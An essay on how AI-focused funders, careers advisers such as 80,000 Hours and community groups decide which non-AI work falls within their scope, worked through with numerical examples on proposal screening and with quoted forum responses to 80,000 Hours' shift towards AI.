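Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, and each takes 20 hours to review. Sixty concern AI and include 12 strong ones. The other 40 include 4 strong ones. Reviewing only the AI proposals takes 1,200 hours and saves 800, but misses 4 strong proposals. Finding a strong proposal takes an average of 100 hours among the AI proposals (1,200 ÷ 12) and 200 hours among the others (800 ÷ 4).

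Finding a strong proposal among the other 40 takes more staff time, but they are still worth reviewing if one more strong proposal is worth over 200 hours of that time. If it is worth 150 hours, the funder should review only the AI proposals, and if it is worth 500, the funder should review everything.

That value depends on the budget. If the funder can afford only 12 grants, each strong outside proposal has to replace a strong AI proposal, so only the difference in value between them counts. If each of the four strong outside proposals is worth 250 staff hours more than the one it replaces, the total gain is 1,000 hours, which justifies the 800 spent on reviewing. If each is worth only 150 hours more, the gain is 600 hours and the funder should not review outside proposals.

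A short first stage can reduce the review time per strong proposal. Staff could spend one hour on each of the 40 outside proposals, then 20 hours on a full review of each of the ten most promising. If those ten include 3 of the 4 strong proposals, the total is 40 + 200 = 240 hours, or 80 hours per strong proposal found.

| Procedure | Hours | Strong proposals found |
|---|---|---|
| Review AI proposals only | 1,200 | 12 |
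| Review AI proposals, with a short first stage for the rest | 1,440 | 15 |
| Review everything fully | 2,000 | 16 |

Few funders would spend another 560 hours to find the sixteenth strong proposal. Real funders also review in stages. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its alignment fund, shortlisted 101 for full applications and announced 60 grants. At 20 hours each, reviewing 800 full proposals would take 16,000 hours, while reviewing 101 would take about 2,000.

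A topical screen would save less time if applicants relabelled their proposals. If 20 of the 40 outsiders, including 2 of the strong ones, rewrote their proposals to mention AI, staff would have to review 80 proposals to find 14 strong ones. The screen would save only 400 hours, and the review time per strong proposal would rise from 100 hours to about 114.

A funder that has never read the other 40 proposals doesn't know that they contain 4 strong ones. It could fully review a random ten of them, which would take 200 hours and turn up one strong proposal on average. But the sample would have a 30% chance of including none, so finding none wouldn't show that the 40 contain none. Samples from several rounds would give a much better estimate of how many strong proposals go unread.

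### Safeguards and what they cost

Staff can require a written causal route for any project whose subject isn't AI. The applicant should name the AI outcome that the project would improve, list the steps in between, and say which step is weakest and what would show within a year that it had failed. This might take half a day. Staff can then see when the chain is long and check some of the estimates, but applicants will learn to write persuasive routes, and the Flemish survey suggests that many will overstate their confidence. It helps if a member of staff rewrites the route without the applicant's adjectives.

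The best protection against suspicious convergence is to require a comparison with the best rejected AI project. If that project would contribute 0.0001 for the same budget, the food research, at 0.00007, is the worse choice, however good its causal route looks. The funder has to keep a ranked list of rejected projects and estimate both contributions in the same way, which might take several hours each time. The comparison also has to use a real rejected project, because a funder can too easily adjust a vague idea of "typical AI work" until the project they favour looks better.

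Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the organisation's habits, but they cost money and delay decisions by weeks, and the quality of their reviews varies. In the Flemish survey, about 70% of respondents admitted that they at least sometimes put too little effort into reviewing an application. Experts in the applicant's field may also want that field funded. For a sewage-testing project, a funder could ask an epidemiologist whether the tests would work and an AI policy researcher whether the warning would change anything about AI. The funder could give each reviewer only the pages they need.

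An expiry date stops a decision from staying in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. A funder might admit mirror-life projects for two years, after which they drop out of scope unless someone makes the case again. This suits estimates that depend on when AGI arrives or on gaps that another funder may fill. The drawback is mostly for grantees, who find it harder to hire people or plan long projects. The funder should therefore apply the date to new applications and honour the grants it has already made.

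These checks don't have to take much time if staff use them only on the few outside projects that reach a full review. If the checks add ten hours to each of the ten reviews in the screening example, the outside proposals take 340 hours, or about 113 per strong proposal, which is still well below 200.

### A topical screen with exceptions

An organisation can combine the two criteria by using topic to decide how a proposal enters the process and contribution to decide whether to fund it. Proposals about AI go straight to a normal review, where staff can still reject them for achieving little or doing harm. Other applicants may send 300 words on how their project would improve AI outcomes. Staff give a fixed number of these projects a full review each round, with the safeguards above.

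The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on new technologies, has a similar but narrower policy. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) lists four areas for AI safety grants, including neurotechnology and security for AI-relevant systems. The institute strongly favours specific directions within those areas, and considers more general proposals case by case, to a far higher standard. Its *Secure AI Grant* adds that it accepts no proposals outside the four areas. A respirator project is therefore ineligible, whatever it might contribute to good AI outcomes.

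A funder focused on AI has a reason to hold projects outside the field to a higher standard: its estimates for unfamiliar work are usually less reliable, and the highest ones are more likely to be flukes. If the estimates were equally reliable, a higher standard would mean turning down outside projects that were better than the AI projects the funder accepted.

Suppose AI projects and outside projects both have an average true value of 2, and that error accounts for half of the variation in estimates for outside projects but only a fifth for AI projects. An outside project estimated at 10 then has an expected true value of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, while an AI project estimated at 8 has 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. The funder should choose the AI project despite its lower estimate. Better evidence about the outside project would shrink the discount from 10 to 6. Because the discount already accounts for weak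 evidence, a funder who applies it shouldn't also set a higher threshold for outside projects for that reason.

Exceptions make the rule less predictable, and predictability was one of the main attractions of screening by topic. Publishing every decision, including refusals, with a paragraph of reasons would help. Someone planning a nuclear careers service could then see that the funder had accepted rehearsals for a US-China crisis but refused a general campaign for smaller arsenals, and could decide whether the 300 words were worth writing.

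## Should funders, advisers and community groups draw the line in the same place?

A funder, a careers adviser and a conference organiser could agree completely about AI and still need different scopes. The funder may be spending money that donors gave for a particular purpose, the adviser may see people who want help with something else, and the organiser may run the only event of its kind.

### How different bodies set their scope

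Coefficient Giving does most of its work on global catastrophic risks (risks of severe harm to people worldwide) through two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes another fund, for work that fits neither. That fund has made over 250 grants totalling more than $400 million. It supports research on catastrophic risks, career changes into the field, and networks of people who work on these risks, including effective altruism.

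Coefficient Giving sorts proposals by topic, but a topical rule excludes less when the funder also has funds for related topics. A respirator maker can apply to the biosecurity fund without explaining how masks improve AI outcomes. Nuclear work fits less easily. A study of nuclear risk could qualify for the cross-cutting fund as research, but rehearsals for a US-China crisis don't match that fund's listed priorities very well, and Coefficient Giving says it focuses primarily on advanced AI and bioengineering.

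The AI Risk Mitigation Fund aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. That goal is compatible with funding any work that contributes to it, but the fund's three focus areas are all about AI: technical alignment research, AI policy, and training more AI safety researchers. Donors who want to support a wider range of work on catastrophic risks can give to the Long-Term Future Fund instead.

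The Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't use any of the three AI criteria. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' 2025 announcement, Oscar Howie, chief of staff to the centre's chief executive, restated its "principles-first" approach. The centre holds that effective altruism is bigger than any one cause, and that its value lies in asking how best to help others and in its tools for answering that question. It therefore tries to get more people to put these principles into practice, whichever cause they choose.

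| Body | What decides whether work is in scope | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI fund | Mainly topic | Respirators, which belong in its biosecurity fund |
| Coefficient Giving's cross-cutting fund | Severity of the risk, if neither dedicated fund covers the work | Routine hospital care |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Topic, although its goal is to reduce risk | Testing sewage for pathogens |
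| Long-Term Future Fund | Effect on catastrophic risks or the long-term future | Malaria nets |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Commitment to comparing ways of helping | Campaigning for one cause whatever the evidence |
| 80,000 Hours, for most new projects | Contribution to good AI outcomes | New research on malaria careers |

### What donors gave for

Someone who spends other people's money may need a narrower scope than she would choose herself. Suppose a manager at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund concluded that a respirator project would do twice as much for AI outcomes as the next alignment grant. A donor who had chosen this fund over the broader Long-Term Future Fund presumably wanted to pay for AI work, and could fairly complain if the manager funded respirators. The manager could instead pass the project to the Long-Term Future Fund, or ask donors for permission to spend, say, 10% of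 the money outside the focus areas.

Broad funds can disappoint donors too. Someone who gives to a catastrophic-risk fund because he worries about pandemics may find that most of his money went to AI. The managers could publish the share of grants in each field so that he knows this before he gives.

A foundation with one main donor has more freedom to choose its scope, but if it supplies most of a field's money, its choice matters more to everyone else. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, and reported that funding had become much more concentrated under Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Todd thought $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy.

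One of his reasons was that a new foundation could find grants that Open Philanthropy had missed. With a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's capital, it would need to find only one missed grant for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made. If those grants were twice as effective as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants, the new foundation's money would do twice as much good. A commenter replied that it would have to find such grants consistently and without high overheads. Open Philanthropy would also change its plans in response, so the new foundation would pay for some work that would have been funded anyway.

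Even with that discount, applicants whom a dominant funder excludes have few other places to go. This doesn't oblige the funder to cover everything. Todd defended Open Philanthropy's limited role in nuclear security partly because small grants in an unfamiliar field take up staff time that could go into larger grants elsewhere. He thought the field would suit medium-sized donors who wanted to specialise, but such donors need to know that the large funder won't pay.

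### When users expect neutral advice

Noah Birnbaum, who helped to run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, wrote under 80,000 Hours' announcement that his group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to sign up for a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. The organisers presented the calls as good for all types of effective altruist careers, but had grown uncomfortable doing so because they knew 80,000 Hours leaned heavily towards AI. After the announcement, he expected the group to stop sending students there.

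A commenter called Jason placed careers advice on a range from client-centred counselling to recruiting for a cause. He pointed out that most therapists try not to let their own opinions steer a client, and said an adviser who believes AI matters most could similarly help a student choose between other fields. He thought 80,000 Hours had never been close to the counselling end and was now moving further from it.

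Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, preferred the new arrangement. He thought that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, being honest about them was far better than giving "the mere appearance of openness". Nanda is right that an adviser who intends to steer people should tell them so. But as Jason pointed out, the adviser first has to decide how much to steer, and having a strong opinion doesn't settle this.

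An honest warning also does little for a student who has nobody else to ask. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that student groups give students a list of advice services and explain what 80,000 Hours might overlook. This would take an organiser very little time, but the list would help only if the other services have room for more people.

Advisers also have to consider how the work would affect the health of the person they are advising, which funders don't need to know to compare projects. One commenter wrote that he might make a decent AI safety worker but had chosen another career, partly because he was sure the work would "totally fry" his nerves. Arden Koehler replied that this was one reason 80,000 Hours didn't recommend the field to everyone.

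### Services that are hard to replace

Jason also argued that organisations have a greater duty to serve every cause if they run core infrastructure that is naturally close to a monopoly, such as the Effective Altruism Forum or university groups. He called this "an enhanced obligation to share the commons". Toby Tremlett replied that this expressed something he felt about looking after the Forum.

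The argument works well for a forum, because people go where the other readers are. If the forum's managers excluded animal welfare, its advocates could build another site, but they would lose most of the audience and the chance to argue with people in other fields. A university group is similar if the campus has only enough interested students for one group.

Jason didn't think careers advice was a natural near-monopoly, since Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already offered it. So he accepted 80,000 Hours' decision, though he would have liked more notice. Other commenters thought he underestimated how hard 80,000 Hours would be to replace. Nick Laing called the alternatives "minnows", and another commenter wrote that newer and smaller projects couldn't fill the gap in the short term.

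Several good careers services can exist side by side, but a new one may need years to win the audience an established one has. An established service that plans to drop a cause therefore has good reason to announce this early and help its successors, but it needn't cover every cause forever. It could also share what it has built. One commenter proposed that other groups record episodes for the 80,000 Hours podcast, with 80,000 Hours free to reject any that weren't good enough. Reviewing episodes would take staff time, but much less than making them.

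Jakob Lohmar offered a simple argument against the shift. At least one effective altruist organisation should give careers advice across causes, 80,000 Hours was very well placed to do it, and so it should. Jason answered that someone could say the same about AI advice. In that case the decision depends on what another organisation could do instead, as these invented scores show:

| | Value of its AI advice | Value of its general advice |
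|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 10 | 8 |
| Another organisation | 3 | 6 |

Suppose 80,000 Hours would score 10 for AI advice and 8 for general advice, and the other organisation would score 3 and 6. The total is 16 if 80,000 Hours takes AI and the other organisation gives general advice, but 11 if they swap. If the other organisation would instead score 7 for AI advice and 2 for general advice, the total is 12 if 80,000 Hours takes AI and 15 if it gives general advice, even though 80,000 Hours is still better at both. Lohmar thought 80,000 Hours' history and brand made it especially suited to general advice. Neither of them estimated how well anyone else would do.

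### A smaller audience

A commenter who worked on AI full-time thought 80,000 Hours would lose people by narrowing its focus. He cited a survey in which about 30% of people who identified as effective altruists said they wouldn't have become involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) describes a 2023 survey on whether people would have become involved if the movement had supported different causes.

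The 30% figure isn't an estimate of how many people an AI focus would put off. Some of those respondents presumably had AI as their top cause. Jamie E and Moss report that AI risk and global poverty received the highest ratings in the 2022 survey. The survey also reached only people who had already joined the movement, and many readers of a careers website never join.

Support for working on several causes seems common. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents to the 2024 survey thought each cause should receive significant resources or more. But someone can want the movement to cover many causes without wanting every organisation in it to do so.

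The loss could even reduce the number of people who go on to help with AI. Romain Barbe, who translated the 80,000 Hours career guide into French, discovered effective altruism while looking for a career that would do good. He was quite sure he would have skipped a website specifically about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave the largest part of a year's donations to AI, and co-founded an organisation he expected to raise money for several AI jobs.

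Koehler accepted that the audience might well shrink, but she hoped that 80,000 Hours would reach new people, such as older readers who respond more to urgency than to the earlier message. She also argued that the shift could increase the organisation's impact even with fewer readers, because some careers do so much more good than others. If 80,000 Hours lost 30% of its readers, the rest would have to contribute about 43% more on average to make up for the loss (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

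Attracting readers through a broad range of topics, as Barbe did, also makes more sense if advanced AI is further away, because a reader who arrives through an article on malaria may take years to move into AI safety. If advanced AI is coming soon, it makes more sense to focus on readers who are ready to work on AI now.

### Trust, and the case for a separate brand

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI stopped improving before it transformed society. Koehler replied that it might suffer, which would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. 80,000 Hours planned to be open about its uncertainty and to tell readers that career plans relying on fast AI progress are bets. Another commenter pointed out that the organisation would gain credibility if it turned out to be right.

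People who change careers have more to lose than the website that advises them. Someone who leaves a vaccine laboratory for a job that makes sense only if AGI arrives by 2030 may struggle to return in 2032 if it hasn't. Advisers can reduce this risk by suggesting skills that would still be useful if AI progressed slowly, though this could rule out some of the fastest ways to help.

Harnes and others suggested putting the AI work under a new name so that 80,000 Hours could remain a general careers service. Koehler said staff were considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours". She leaned weakly towards changing the existing one, because a new site would take a lot of work and need time to find an audience. She also thought an organisation that judged causes impartially should tell its existing readers what it had concluded.

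David Reinstein worried that if 80,000 Hours kept its old name, people would assume it still covered careers in global health and so would not start a service of their own. A clearer rebrand could make the gap in global health careers advice easier to see. Another commenter thought a public image matching the staff's priorities would help 80,000 Hours hire people with deep knowledge of AI.

A separate brand seems most worthwhile if the general service would keep its own staff and budget. Cody Fenwick said that 80,000 Hours had no separate non-AI section to spin off, so the old name would have covered a website that hardly anyone was updating. Readers might have trusted that site too much.

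### Promising to reverse course

80,000 Hours had said that it would identify warning signs that its strategy was failing. A commenter called untanglerfish wanted it to make a firmer commitment by promising to return to a broader focus if annual investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The commenter suggested that people who worked on other causes could then be more confident that the change was reversible.

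The conditions are hard to choose. Investment could fall because of a recession while existing systems continue to improve. A model could pass a benchmark but still be unable to do most jobs, and a model that fails it could still be dangerous. AGI forecasts have moved later and then earlier again since the announcement, so a rule that followed them closely might have made the organisation change direction twice.

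Waiting until 2030 is also risky, because the writers who know about other fields may have left by then and readers may have found other sites. A smaller commitment might work better. For instance, 80,000 Hours could promise to give a fifth of its writing time to other causes within six months of its own median forecast for AGI moving beyond 2040. It could also set a condition that doesn't depend on the date of AGI, such as evidence that the narrower website sends fewer people into useful AI work than the broad one did.

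An organisation's leaders could break even a published commitment if they changed their minds, but they would have to explain why, and outsiders could judge the explanation.

### Who fills the gap?

When 80,000 Hours announced its change, it named Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as alternatives. Conor Barnes, who works on its job board, described a rough split in which 80,000 Hours covers existential risks, Probably Good leans towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covers animal welfare. Under this split, someone looking for a nuclear or biosecurity job could still use the 80,000 Hours board. The change left a clearer gap in new research and written advice on the parts of those fields that have little to do with AI.

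A commenter asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to create a job board, articles and an advice service covering all causes. Zachary Robinson, the centre's chief executive, wanted these to exist but didn't think the centre was the right place for them, because it had other priorities and no significant staff for careers advice. He hoped to hear more from Probably Good, which had just announced it was restarting individual advice. So the centre's principles-first approach means supporting people in every cause, but not necessarily providing every service they need.

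Manuel Allgaier, another commenter, saw room for a service to help school leavers decide whether, where and what to study, and for a website to combine the three job boards. He offered to help with both but didn't plan to start either.

All of these people behaved reasonably, but a gap can remain because everyone hopes somebody else will fill it. Suppose three organisations each have a 40% chance of starting a nuclear careers service if they think nobody else will. The chance that none of them does is 0.6³, or about 22%. If each hears that the other two are interested and its own chance drops to 20%, the chance that nobody starts one rises to about 51%.

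Small groups can replace some of what they lose. One student organiser said his group already required new members to discuss their careers with a mentor, using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours. He thought the mentors most helped people who were curious about effective altruism or had questions about graduate school. A student mentor is much less likely to know, for example, which government office hires arms inspectors.

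A new nuclear or biosecurity careers service might get money from Coefficient Giving's cross-cutting fund, which supports career changes by people who want to reduce catastrophic risks. It would still need a founder who knew the field. The best measure of whether the service had filled the gap would be how many people received good advice from it.

Gaps are harder to fill when several organisations narrow at once. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, the forum user BiologyTranslated listed other organisations that seemed to be changing direction, including a course provider that had moved from biosecurity towards AI. If three organisations each have a 30% chance of narrowing to AI and decide independently, the chance that all three will narrow is about 3%. If they all rely on the same forecasts, it could be as high as 30%.

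BiologyTranslated also objected that 80,000 Hours had given no warning. One person replied that advance notice would have done little beyond reducing the shock. BiologyTranslated answered that it would have given organisations such as Probably Good time to prepare. This seems right, since even three months would let another service recruit an adviser before the new users arrived. Giving notice also causes little delay, because the organisation can start its new work while the old service winds down.

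### Comparisons that nobody makes

Rethink Priorities estimated in 2025 how ten organisations divided their prioritisation work. It counted staff as full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers made one, and sorted their work into three types:

| What the staff compare | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions within one cause | 198.1 | 89% |
| Whole causes | 19.5 | 9% |
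| Individual interventions in different causes | about 4 | 2% |

People can compare options within one cause, such as malaria nets and malaria vaccines, or compare whole causes, such as global health and AI. Very few people compared a particular malaria programme with a particular AI project.

The figures are rough because Rethink Priorities worked partly from staff lists and had to guess how people spent their time. It also counted all the researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI as doing prioritisation within one cause, although much research on AI threats doesn't involve ranking anything. It put them at 32 full-time equivalents, including part-time affiliates and short-term fellows, but leaving them out lowers the 89% only to 88%. Rethink Priorities also has an interest in the result, since its own staff did more than four-fifths of the work comparing interventions across causes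 and it has since launched a fund for more of it.

Before 80,000 Hours announced that it was narrowing its focus, Rethink Priorities would have counted about three full-time equivalents there as comparing causes, one as comparing interventions across causes and one as working within a cause. After the announcement, Rethink Priorities counted all five as working within a cause, which cut its total for work comparing interventions across causes by about a fifth.

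Separate scopes can lead to poor choices even when everyone chooses well within their own. Suppose an organisation has an AI fund and a biosecurity fund, all grants cost the same, and someone could score every proposal for the total good it would do:

| | AI fund | Biosecurity fund |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest proposal accepted | 5 | 10 |
| Best proposal rejected | 4 | 9 |

The AI staff are right to choose a grant scored 5 over one scored 4, and the biosecurity staff are right to choose a 10 over a 9. But moving the money for one grant from AI to biosecurity would fund a 9 instead of a 5, and neither team will notice this unless somebody sees both lists.

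The 2% estimate doesn't show how common comparisons between AI and biosecurity are, because Rethink Priorities often treated all catastrophic risks as one cause. It counted five people at Open Philanthropy who worked on priorities within catastrophic risks, and they may well have compared the two fields. Comparisons with global health or animal welfare were probably rarer.

The two teams could find such mistakes without scoring every proposal. Once a year, they could exchange their weakest accepted proposal and their best rejected one, then compare all four. They would still have to agree on how to weigh a safer AI system against a smaller pandemic. If they judged the same fund's proposals to be better for several years, the organisation would have good reason to change the budgets.

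Community groups could host comparisons like this, but a discussion with a broad label may still be mostly about one topic. One reader complained that all but three points in Todd's 2024 summary of catastrophic risks were about AI. Todd replied that he was especially interested in AI and had the impression that over 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risks went to AI safety or related issues. Another commenter, David Nash, objected to posts and events marketed as being about catastrophic risks but mainly about one topic. He thought separate labels for AI, biological and nuclear risks would serve people in all these fields better.

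He made an exception for events about prioritising among the risks or supporting work across them. An organiser following his advice could hold separate meetings on AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, and reserve the broad label for a session where fund managers defend their weakest accepted grants to one another.
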